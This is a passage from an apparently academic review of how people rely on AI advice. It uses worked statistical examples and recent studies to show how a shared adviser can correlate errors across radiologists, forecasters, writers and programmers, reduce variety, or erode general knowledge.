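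These results don't rule out the decline that Budzyń and colleagues found. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The tool also had no significant effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, so they may not have come to depend on it.

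The effect on skill may also depend on what people learn with the tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with such a tool improved doctors' later independent performance, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors. The evidence so far makes loss of skill plausible but doesn't establish how large or common it is. None of these studies followed doctors over many years of use.

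### Why other studies find too little reliance

Many studies find that people take too little advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, when people disagreed with the advice, they adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was correct and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

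These figures aren't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's, because many people who "followed" a wrong answer to a puzzle would have given that answer anyway. But since Shaw and Nave assigned access to the assistant at random, we can estimate how many answers it changed. When it was wrong, people with access solved 14.3 percentage points fewer puzzles than people without it. They consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the others, it lowered their accuracy by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points where they consulted it. Without it, they would have solved about 45.8% of these puzzles, so the wrong advice turned about 27 / 45.8 = 59% of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones. By the same reasoning, right advice corrected about 85% of the answers that would have been wrong.

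| | Shaw and Nave, first experiment (estimated) | Berger and colleagues, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to right advice | 85% | 34% |
| Switch to wrong advice | 59% | 20% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Response bias, c | −0.6 | 0.6 |

People discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice in both Shaw and Nave's experiment and the datasets. Their bias favoured the advice in the experiment but their own answers in the datasets. Poor discrimination can therefore lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance.

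The bias may differ because people defend a judgment once they have recorded it. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues recorded a first judgment before people could see the advice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Berger and colleagues found the same tendency to ignore correct advice in all ten datasets, and only five of those had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice.

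The kind of adviser may also contribute to the gap between 34% and 85%, but its effect looks too small to explain the whole gap. Most of the ten datasets concern predictive tools, and people probably rely more on a chat assistant's fluent answer than on a label. But people also resisted right advice in the one dataset with replies from ChatGPT, although many of those replies were noncommittal. The evaluators in Lane and colleagues' experiment received text from a language model and became only 19% more likely to agree with it.

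People may also follow advice more when they know less. This fits the film questions, on which people working alone were right about 27% of the time and had little confidence in their answers. It fits the other evidence less well. Shaw and Nave's participants were 65% confident without the assistant but still followed it. In one of the ten datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time unaided, close to chance, yet they tended to stick to their own judgment.

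A better explanation may be that people give way more readily when they have no answer in mind as the advice arrives. People form an impression of a hotel review as soon as they read it, even if the impression is worthless, but someone who doesn't remember the colour of a turtle in a film has no answer to defend. The puzzles fall in between, because a person may be able to solve one but consult the assistant before starting. This would also explain why it made little difference whether the film answers appeared on request or automatically. It remains a conjecture, because none of these studies kept the question and the adviser the same and varied whether people had already formed an answer.

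If the conjecture is right, the same radiologist could rely too little on one adviser and too much on another. She usually forms an impression of a mammogram within moments of seeing it, so she may dismiss a tool's correct warning about a faint distortion. When she asks a chat assistant about a rare condition she has never seen, she may have no view of her own and so accept a wrong answer.

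## How a shared adviser makes many people err alike

A radiologist who defers to an adviser takes on some of its errors. If her colleagues defer to the same adviser, they take on the same errors. This can leave the group worse off even when every member uses the advice as well as she can.

### Better estimates, worse average

Suppose ten radiologists estimate a tumour's width and the hospital averages their estimates. Each forms her own estimate, then sees one from a predictive tool that shows everyone the same number. If w is her weight of advice, then:

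final estimate = (1 − w) × her own estimate + w × the advice

Say each radiologist's own estimates have an error variance of 1, the tool's have an error variance of 0.25, nobody leans in one direction, and all the errors are independent. The error variance of her final estimate is then:

(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 0.25

This is smallest when w is 0.8, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The tool has cut her error variance by four-fifths.

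When the hospital averages the ten final estimates, the radiologists' own errors mostly cancel, and their contribution to the error variance shrinks from 0.04 to 0.004. The tool's error is the same in all ten estimates, so its contribution stays at 0.16. The average therefore has an error variance of 0.164, compared with 1/10 = 0.10 without the tool. The final estimates have an error correlation of 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, so averaging all ten reduces the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent estimates would.

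Each radiologist used the advice sensibly, giving her own estimate little weight because it was less accurate than the tool's, but the accuracy of the average depended on those ten separate estimates. The hospital would get a more accurate result by collecting the unaided estimates and counting the advice once. The ten radiologists have a total precision (one divided by error variance) of 10 and the tool has a precision of 4, so weighting each source by its precision gives a combined estimate with an error variance of 1/14 ≈ 0.071.

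The hospital would get the same 0.071 if each radiologist moved only 2/7 (about 29%) of the way towards the advice before the hospital averaged their estimates, but each radiologist's own error variance would then be 0.53 instead of 0.2. The best weight on the advice is therefore much lower for the group than for any of its members. People typically move a third of the way towards advice, according to the evidence that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. If tested individually, they would seem to rely on it too little. But if these ten radiologists moved that far, their average would have an error variance of 0.072, almost the lowest possible.

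The size of the group matters a great deal:

| Number of radiologists | Average without advice | Average when each uses the advice at w = 0.8 | Unaided estimates pooled, advice counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

With fewer than six radiologists, the average improves even though everyone uses the same tool. Two radiologists lose almost nothing by each using the advice separately, so a hospital that averages two measurements has little reason to worry about this effect, while a platform that averages hundreds of forecasts has much more. These figures apply only to averages. If a woman is called back when either of two radiologists is worried, shared misses can cancel out the benefit of better individual accuracy, as in the earlier example of a second opinion.

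### When people already share the mistake

Real radiologists' errors are not independent. Suppose half of each radiologist's error variance comes from an error that all ten share, perhaps because dense tissue hides the tumour's edge, so they all err in the same direction. The average of their unaided estimates then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, and adding more radiologists cannot bring it below 0.5.

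Suppose each radiologist now moves halfway towards the advice, whose error is still independent of theirs. This halves all of their own errors, including the shared one, so the variance from those errors falls to a quarter of 0.55, or 0.1375. The tool's error adds 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625. The error variance of the group's average therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.20.

The reversal comes from the shared error and not from the lower weight:

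| Average of ten radiologists | No advice | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Advice counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Half of the error variance shared | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Advice with an independent error improves the group's average if its error variance is less than (2 − w)/w times that of the unaided average, where w is the weight people give the advice. At a weight of 0.8, this multiple is 1.5. The tool's error variance of 0.25 is therefore too high when the unaided average has a variance of 0.10 (a limit of 0.15), but well within the limit when that variance is 0.55 (a limit of 0.825). Advice helps a group when it corrects mistakes people already share, but it can do harm when their mistakes would have cancelled out anyway.

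But an adviser can't correct a mistake that it makes too. If the tool was trained on radiologists' measurements, it may reproduce their shared error. Suppose its error variance is still 0.25, but its error is now one part of the error that all ten radiologists share. When the radiologists move halfway towards the advice, that part still contributes 0.25. The rest of the shared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the radiologists' separate errors contribute 0.0125. The total is 0.325 instead of 0.20, although the tool is as accurate as before. A tester should therefore compare the adviser's errors with those of unaided people, as well as measuring how many errors it makes.

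### Whether different products restore independence

Letting a hospital's radiologists use different tools may not solve the problem, because the tools' errors can also be correlated. In the example with independent human errors, the average of the ten radiologists' unaided judgments has an error variance of 0.10. Suppose they split among three equally accurate products, with three or four people using each. The variance falls to 0.06 if the products' errors are unrelated, but rises to 0.14 if the errors have a correlation of 0.77. At 0.56, the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models of 2026, it is 0.12. The group does better with advice than without it only if the correlation is below about 0.4.

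The 0.77 is the mean correlation across three pairs of models in Spiro's study: 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The 568 questions came from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and had been settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model received a question and its background and returned one probability. Because the models' training data included later text, it may have contained some of the answers. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models gave extreme probabilities that proved right. Leaving these out raised the correlation to 0.78.

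Comparing every forecast for a question with the same outcome inflates the correlation, as the coin-tossing example showed. Spiro's results allow a rough estimate of how much. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, and the models' errors had a variance of about 0.16. If the crowd's error came entirely from the unpredictability of the events, that unpredictability alone would give the models a correlation of about 0.084 / 0.16 = 0.5, even if they shared no mistakes. The rest of the 0.77 correlation would then come from shared mistakes.

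All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. This is better evidence of a shared mistake. The correlation doesn't measure this common bias, and averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove it.

### Have forecasters started to err like the models?

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using the 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved towards what the models later predicted.

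The crowd's forecast had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models should both move towards the truth as evidence arrives, even if neither copies the other. Spiro therefore fitted a regression that also included the distance from the crowd's earlier forecast to the actual outcome. In that regression, the crowd moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

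The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. It provides stronger evidence against large effects, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, and even the upper end would be a small shift.

A bigger problem with the test is that nobody could have consulted these models in February 2023. Spiro collected their forecasts in 2025, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have given different ones. The forecasters were also unlikely to defer to an assistant, since the crowd's mean squared error was about half that of Claude, the best of the three models. Even if a few people had copied one, the median that Metaculus publishes would hardly have moved. We can therefore learn little from the result about ordinary users of today's chat assistants.

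Spiro's last test compared which topics the crowd and the models misjudged most. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average lean on each of five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' lean. For example, both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 points. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases that people already had. If so, they resemble the tool that learned radiologists' shared error, and would be poor at correcting the crowd. But a correlation across five topics is very weak evidence. The first correlation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the change between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

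### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A chat assistant may give people different answers, which could help a group. If half of the advice's error variance in the ten-radiologist example were independent from one answer to the next, the average would have an error variance of 0.09 instead of 0.16. How much chat assistants reduce variety therefore depends on how similar their answers are, both within the same model and across different models.

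Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description. The study covers more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at settings that allow a lot of randomness, and the researchers measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto.

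When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers call this similarity, both among one model's answers and across different models, an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that combining several models may not produce real variety.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but think that the similarity scores exaggerate how much. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to different requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a topic. So Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time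 as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

Some excess similarity remains. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the models' 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. When the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. People who ask questions in their own words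 may therefore get somewhat more varied answers than in a test with one fixed prompt.

Neither study can show whether the models' answers are less varied than people's, because neither has a usable set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour the river may be accurately reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three requests, but suspected that most of the people had used a language model to write them. The studies also measure variety in wording and ideas, not errors, since a request for a metaphor has no correct answer.

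### Models that try to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 301 people with 16 models on twelve simple tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second had to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third had to avoid matching it. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward.

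The table shows how often two randomly paired answers were the same:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the instruction to differ, but they remained more alike than people. Their written reasoning shows that they usually understood the task and looked for an obscure answer. They probably still matched because copies of one model tend to find the same obscure answer. The models were able to produce alternatives. When the researchers asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, and two different models 4%.

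Individual models varied widely around the average. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 93% of the time when told to differ, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step were better at differing than those that don't. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

When nobody asks for matching or differing answers, using different models cuts agreement from 58% to 37%, which is still well over twice the human rate. As with the metaphors, these tasks have no wrong answers, so the experiment shows similar choices and not similar errors. It also tested only models answering alone. People who consult them may overrule or adapt what they read, so only an experiment on people can show how much of the similarity carries over to their decisions.

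### Less new knowledge to learn from

The calculations so far treat people's own knowledge as fixed. But relying on AI for years could reduce it, because people who get answers from an adviser may discover less that others can use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen.

In the model, a doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about the patient in front of her. The specific knowledge is worthless without the general. When she works hard on a case, she learns about the patient and adds slightly to what her profession knows. She gets almost no personal benefit from adding to the profession's knowledge, so she considers only the benefit of learning about the patient when deciding how hard to work. The AI adviser gives her specific knowledge of a fixed accuracy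 and adds nothing to general knowledge. Better advice therefore gives her less reason to work hard.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, E is what one generation's effort adds to it, and D is how much the world changes before the next generation, then:

1 / (next generation's X) = 1 / (X + E) + D

Suppose X is 4, E is 1 and D is 0.05. Effort raises the precision from 4 to 5, an error variance of 0.20. Change in the world adds 0.05 to that variance, so the next generation starts at 0.25, which is again a precision of 4. Each generation's effort only replaces the knowledge that goes out of date. If an AI adviser halved that effort and effort then stayed at that level, precision would gradually fall to about 2.9. In the model, precision would fall further, because doctors with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case and so study less.

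Whether this spiral can destroy general knowledge altogether depends on how sharply effort responds to its reward. Economists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find a critical elasticity of 4.

The reason is how effort changes when little general knowledge is left. If the remaining precision, X, halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter, because the loss to change is proportional to the square of X. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so it falls only to about 71% of its earlier level. If the elasticity of effort to reward is 4, effort falls to 0.71⁴, or about a quarter, which is just enough to maintain what is left. If the elasticity is lower, people do more than enough and knowledge recovers, but if it is higher, they do too little and knowledge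 keeps shrinking towards zero.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice lowers general knowledge, but the level settles above zero. When it is above 4, a society can keep a high level of general knowledge only if it starts with enough; otherwise it loses all of it. In this case, more accurate advice raises the starting level needed, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge.

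In both cases, under a technical condition, long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy and falls if accuracy rises further. In the model, better sharing of what people discover always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. A value of 4 would be high, since a 10% fall in the reward for effort would then cut effort by about a third. Radiologists seem unlikely to respond so strongly while they have to meet professional standards, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that required medical training makes effort less elastic. The exact threshold also depends on the model's assumptions about how knowledge turns into good decisions. The milder prediction, that better advice lowers general knowledge without destroying it, seems more relevant to medicine.

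Even that prediction depends on AI contributing little general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design proteins. In a version of the model where AI also generates data, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the other main results hold as long as those data can't fully replace human effort. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may use the time AI saves them to investigate harder problems and share what they find. If people generally did so, the mechanism would not operate.

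The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, relative to comparable platforms. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites rather than stopped working things out. The total amount of new knowledge might not have fallen, even though less of it was public.

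The formal model assumes that the adviser's accuracy never changes. In practice, an adviser that learns from people's work could get worse, or stop improving, as people produce less of it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a separate theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several AI systems trained on local or specialised data with one global system worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world.

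Mammography has some protection against this loop, because biopsies show whether a woman has cancer, whatever the radiologists thought. But radiologists decide who gets a biopsy. If hospitals share a tool that leads their radiologists to dismiss the same kind of faint distortion, few women with it will get a biopsy. The tool's next set of training data will then contain few confirmed cancers of that kind, at least until the tumours grow large enough to be found another way.

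## What studies find about variety across people

Whether a shared adviser makes people's errors more alike depends on how closely they follow it and which mistakes they already share. Theory alone therefore can't predict a given adviser's effect on a group, and studies of people have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used different comparisons.

### Judgments with a right answer

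The concern about groups predates today's chat assistants. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) combined a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received AI advice became more accurate, but their choices converged and they lost "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. For example, a radiologist might recognise a rare tumour that a tool always labels benign, but if she starts deferring to the label, nobody benefits from what she knows. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with advice did far worse than groups without it.

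He and colleagues found almost the reverse in two experiments on lung-cancer diagnosis. The participants were medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital who had no experience of diagnosing from scans. After a lecture and a short workshop on ten cases, each student judged whether the growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous. Half of them were. The advice came from a predictive tool that outlined the growth, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. The tool was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

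The first experiment divided 336 students into four groups. One saw the tool's output in the workshop, one saw it while diagnosing, one saw it both times, and one never saw it. The second experiment divided 240 students into three groups. One never saw the output, one saw it only for the first 15 scans, and one saw it in the workshop without the list of features. All three groups read the last 15 scans unaided, and the results below come from those scans. Each committee is a simulated majority vote among three students from the same group.

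| When students saw the tool's output | Each student right | Committee right | Committee if errors were independent | Dependence penalty | Penalty as a share of what full copying would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: never | 68% | 70% | 76% | 6 points | 0.8 |
| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% | 7 points | 0.8 |
| While diagnosing only | 75% | 83% | 85% | 2 points | 0.2 |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% | 2 points | 0.2 |
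| Second experiment: never | 78% | 82% | 87% | 5 points | 0.6 |
| First 15 scans only | 88% | 93% | 96% | 3 points | 0.4 |
| Workshop only, reduced version | 82% | 86% | 92% | 6 points | 0.6 |

(The last column is approximate, because it comes from rounded figures.)

Advice during diagnosis made committees much more accurate, and it helped them more than it helped individual students. Voting added 8 points to a student's accuracy when the students had advice, but only 2 points when they didn't, because without advice they tended to err on the same scans.

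### Rarer errors or fewer shared ones?

The shared error index, the average number of colleagues who made the same error, fell from 47.15 without advice to 25.70 with advice during diagnosis. Some of that fall was bound to happen, since the index drops whenever errors become rarer. Each student had 83 colleagues in her group, so one can compare the index with what chance would produce:

| | No advice | Advice while diagnosing |
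|---|---|---|
| Scans each student gets wrong | 32% | 25% |
| Colleagues who would share an error by chance | 26.6 | 20.8 |
| Colleagues who did share it | 47.15 | 25.70 |
| Approximate error correlation | 0.36 | 0.08 |

If errors had become rarer but their correlation had stayed at 0.36, the index would have fallen only to about 43. If the index had instead stayed at 1.8 times the chance level, it would have fallen to about 37. Rarer errors therefore explain between a sixth and a half of the fall, depending on the calculation, and the rest came from errors becoming less dependent on one another.

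The second experiment gives a weaker result. Students who had used the tool on the first 15 scans had an index of 20.28, compared with 30.48 for those who had never used it. If these figures cover the same last 15 scans as the accuracy results, the error correlation fell only from about 0.21 to 0.16, and the ratio to chance rose from 1.8 to 2.1. Rarer errors would then account for at least 60% of the fall in the index, and perhaps all of it.

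In the first experiment, the tool seems to have corrected a mistake that the students had in common. Committees without advice diagnosed cancer on 42% of the benign scans, so many students must have mistaken the same harmless growths for cancer. Committees of students who had advice only during diagnosis misdiagnosed 13% of the benign scans, but they missed 22% of cancers, compared with 18% without advice. Only the committees of students who had advice in both phases improved on both measures, missing 9% of cancers and misdiagnosing 13% of benign scans. The dependence penalty alone would not show a difference between the two groups that had advice.

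The students also kept judging for themselves. Those who had advice only while diagnosing agreed with the tool on 77% of the scans it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. If they had all copied the tool, each would have been right 83% of the time instead of 75%. Their committees would also have been right 83% of the time, which is no more often than they actually were. Committees of students who had advice in both phases were right 89% of the time, more often than the tool alone.

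In the workshop alone, the penalty after AI input rose from 6 to 7 points. He and colleagues read this as a sign that the training made errors more alike, but the rise is weak evidence because the penalty also depends on how accurate the members are. Full copying lowers the accuracy of a three-person committee the most when its members are right about 79% of the time, so the loss from full copying grew from 7.8 to 8.6 points as the students improved from 68% to 71%. If their errors had stayed exactly as dependent as before, the penalty would still have risen to about 6.6 points, which rounds to 7. Their committees also became 3 points more accurate, so the training did not harm the group.

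The very small p-values that He and colleagues report for differences in the penalty are weak evidence that the differences would recur with other students or other scans. They come from 5,000 simulated rounds that all drew on the same students and the same 30 scans, so more rounds would make the p-values smaller without testing whether the differences hold more widely.

### Why the two results differ

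Advice can make a crowd much weaker only if the crowd was strong without it. The unaided students in China gained little from voting, so advice could not reduce that gain by much. Fügener and colleagues' unaided groups must have gained much more from combining their judgments, because the groups that received advice did far worse than they did.

Finding out whether the advice made students lose knowledge that the tool lacked would require comparing students with and without advice on the five scans that the tool got wrong. Students who had advice while diagnosing were right on 67% of them. If unaided students were right on 90%, the advice caused such a loss, even though it made the committees better overall, but if they were right on only 60%, it did not.

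The students were also beginners, and He and colleagues caution that experts may respond differently. They estimate that experienced radiologists are right on 78% to 93% of comparable scans, so radiologists may share fewer mistakes that a tool could correct, and might also reject more of its bad advice.

### Chess openings

People can also become more alike in their methods. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,251 people who played against bots on Lichess, a chess website. After a game, players can ask a chess engine to grade every move and show better ones. The engine gives no advice during play, so it can affect later games only through what players learn from its feedback.

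Riedl and Bogert measured the variety of openings, the standard sequences of first moves in a game. Players who had asked for more feedback used a narrower range of openings as a group, with a correlation of −0.59 between past feedback and variety. But people who seek feedback may differ in other ways from those who don't, so they also looked at 42 updates to the website, 24 of which concerned the feedback feature.

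In the 15 days after an update to that feature, the variety of openings across the website was 0.14 standard deviations lower than in the 15 days before. The drop was 0.27 when comparing the 30 days before and after. After the other 18 updates, variety rose by 0.19 in the 15-day comparison and 0.17 in the 30-day one. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation, because most players wouldn't have known an update was coming.

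The effect is small, however. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical day to about the 44th percentile. The fall was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and randomly chosen dates showed a non-significant fall of 0.06, almost half as large. The researchers counted an update as related to the feature if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which only roughly indicates whether the update changed how people used the engine. The result for 30-day windows is statistically much stronger.

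Specialising in fewer openings may serve a player well, but these players don't seem to have become more skilled. Players who used the feedback appeared to improve, but Riedl and Bogert found no average effect on the quality of play once they accounted for motivated players seeking more feedback. That estimate depends on indirect measures of motivation, such as how soon people played again.

### Stories and ideas

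Much of the research on language models and variety started from an experiment on fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group had no AI, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of those who could request ideas, 88% did so at least once.

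A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing at first which writers had access to AI. Access to one AI idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4% and of usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 3.7%. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

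The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they could get five. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI were also just over 4 points more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, on the same kind of scale. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the convergence to GPT-4 giving different writers similar ideas, rather than to the use of AI itself.

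More recent reviews' estimates of AI's typical effect on variety range from small to large. The broadest review, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), pooled 61 effects from 19 studies of people creating things with and without AI. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that outputs were 0.334 standard deviations more similar with AI. If similarity scores are normally distributed, a random score from people with AI would be higher than a random score from people without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

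An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss of variety when people worked with AI, at 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). That estimate was based on only six observations, so the newer figure deserves more weight.

The effect also varies with the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan suggests that people lean more on the AI's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution. A doctor who asks a chat assistant how to treat a patient also has a defined problem, so doctors' decisions might converge as much, but this is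 a guess because none of the four kinds of task in the review was a professional decision.

de Rooij and Biskjaer also report signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, and that published essays and artworks have become slightly more uniform since AI tools spread. Both findings come from small subsets of the studies. The second also compares different periods, so other changes in what people write and paint could have contributed.

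Comparisons of AI and human output often show much larger differences, which are easy to mistake for effects on people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it examined, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. One dataset contained 774 ideas from 42 Dutch students and 781 from GPT-3, so it compared many people with a single model. Dolan also describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which answers from 22 chatbots resembled one another more than those of 102 people did.

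### When AI ideas increased variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that AI ideas can make people's ideas more varied. More than 800 volunteers proposed creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe after seeing examples. Some saw only examples from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many from ChatGPT mixed in. When people saw many AI examples, their ideas differed more from one another, and this variety grew faster over the experiment. Their ideas were no more creative, however, and seeing only a few AI examples did not increase variety.

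This result is compatible with the finding about stories because the comparison groups differed. Doshi and Hauser compared people who could see AI ideas with people who saw no ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who saw other people's ideas, which can also narrow what someone thinks of. If three people in a row suggest turning the tyre into a swing, the fourth may think of playgrounds. The researchers always showed participants the most recent ideas from their own condition, so groups without AI may have kept returning to a few themes that new ideas from ChatGPT would have interrupted.

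Which comparison is right depends on how people work. Without an AI adviser, radiologists who read scans alone would get no advice, while a team that discusses every case would still hear colleagues' opinions, which also make judgments more alike. So an AI adviser that would reduce variety among people who otherwise work alone might leave a team's variety unchanged or even increase it.

### Computer code

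Most studies of writing can't easily tell whether people have come to share ideas or only wording. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* summarises an opinion paper in which researchers argue that chatbots are standardising how people write and reason. Burtch (2026) replies in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* that people can come to use similar wording without coming to think alike.

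Burtch examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors write code to make predictions from data. To separate differences in the text of the code from differences in what it does, Burtch used one measure that compared the literal text and another that used embeddings designed to capture what code does. On test programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, the embeddings grouped programs by method, while the text measure grouped them by naming style.

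The clearest convergence was in the choice of random seed, a number programmers often set so that a program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs. Which number they choose hardly matters, and many choose 42, a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose by 0.3 percentage points per month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 points per month afterwards, reaching 92% in May 2026.

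The text of the programs became more alike too. The average distance between two programs in the same contest fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, which added up to about 9% of its starting level by mid-2026. Variable names and routines for loading and plotting data converged most, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The average distance between approaches showed no statistically significant change.

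That null result does not rule out that approaches converged as fast as the text did, because the 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in approach runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006. A second measure estimates how many independent directions the programs in a contest vary in, and it gives stronger evidence that approaches stayed varied. It fell clearly for text, but for approach even the lower end of the interval implies a decline of less than one direction out of 25 by mid-2026.

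Some evidence also suggests that approaches did not stay as varied. In contests where more programs had comments that looked AI-written, the approaches were more similar, though this link was only about half as strong as the one for text. Because the study compares time periods, other changes on the website may have affected the results. The pattern was similar among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers who rely on AI probably don't explain the pattern.

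Burtch suggests that people converge on whatever they leave to the assistant. A Kaggle competitor may specify an algorithm but not a random seed, so the assistant supplies its usual one. By this account, a radiologist who decides what a scan shows and asks a chat assistant to write it up would leave only the wording to the assistant. If she instead asked it what the scan shows, she would be leaving it the judgment, and her errors could become more like those of other users. Kaggle competitors also have a reason to differ that radiologists don't, because they are rewarded for beating rivals.

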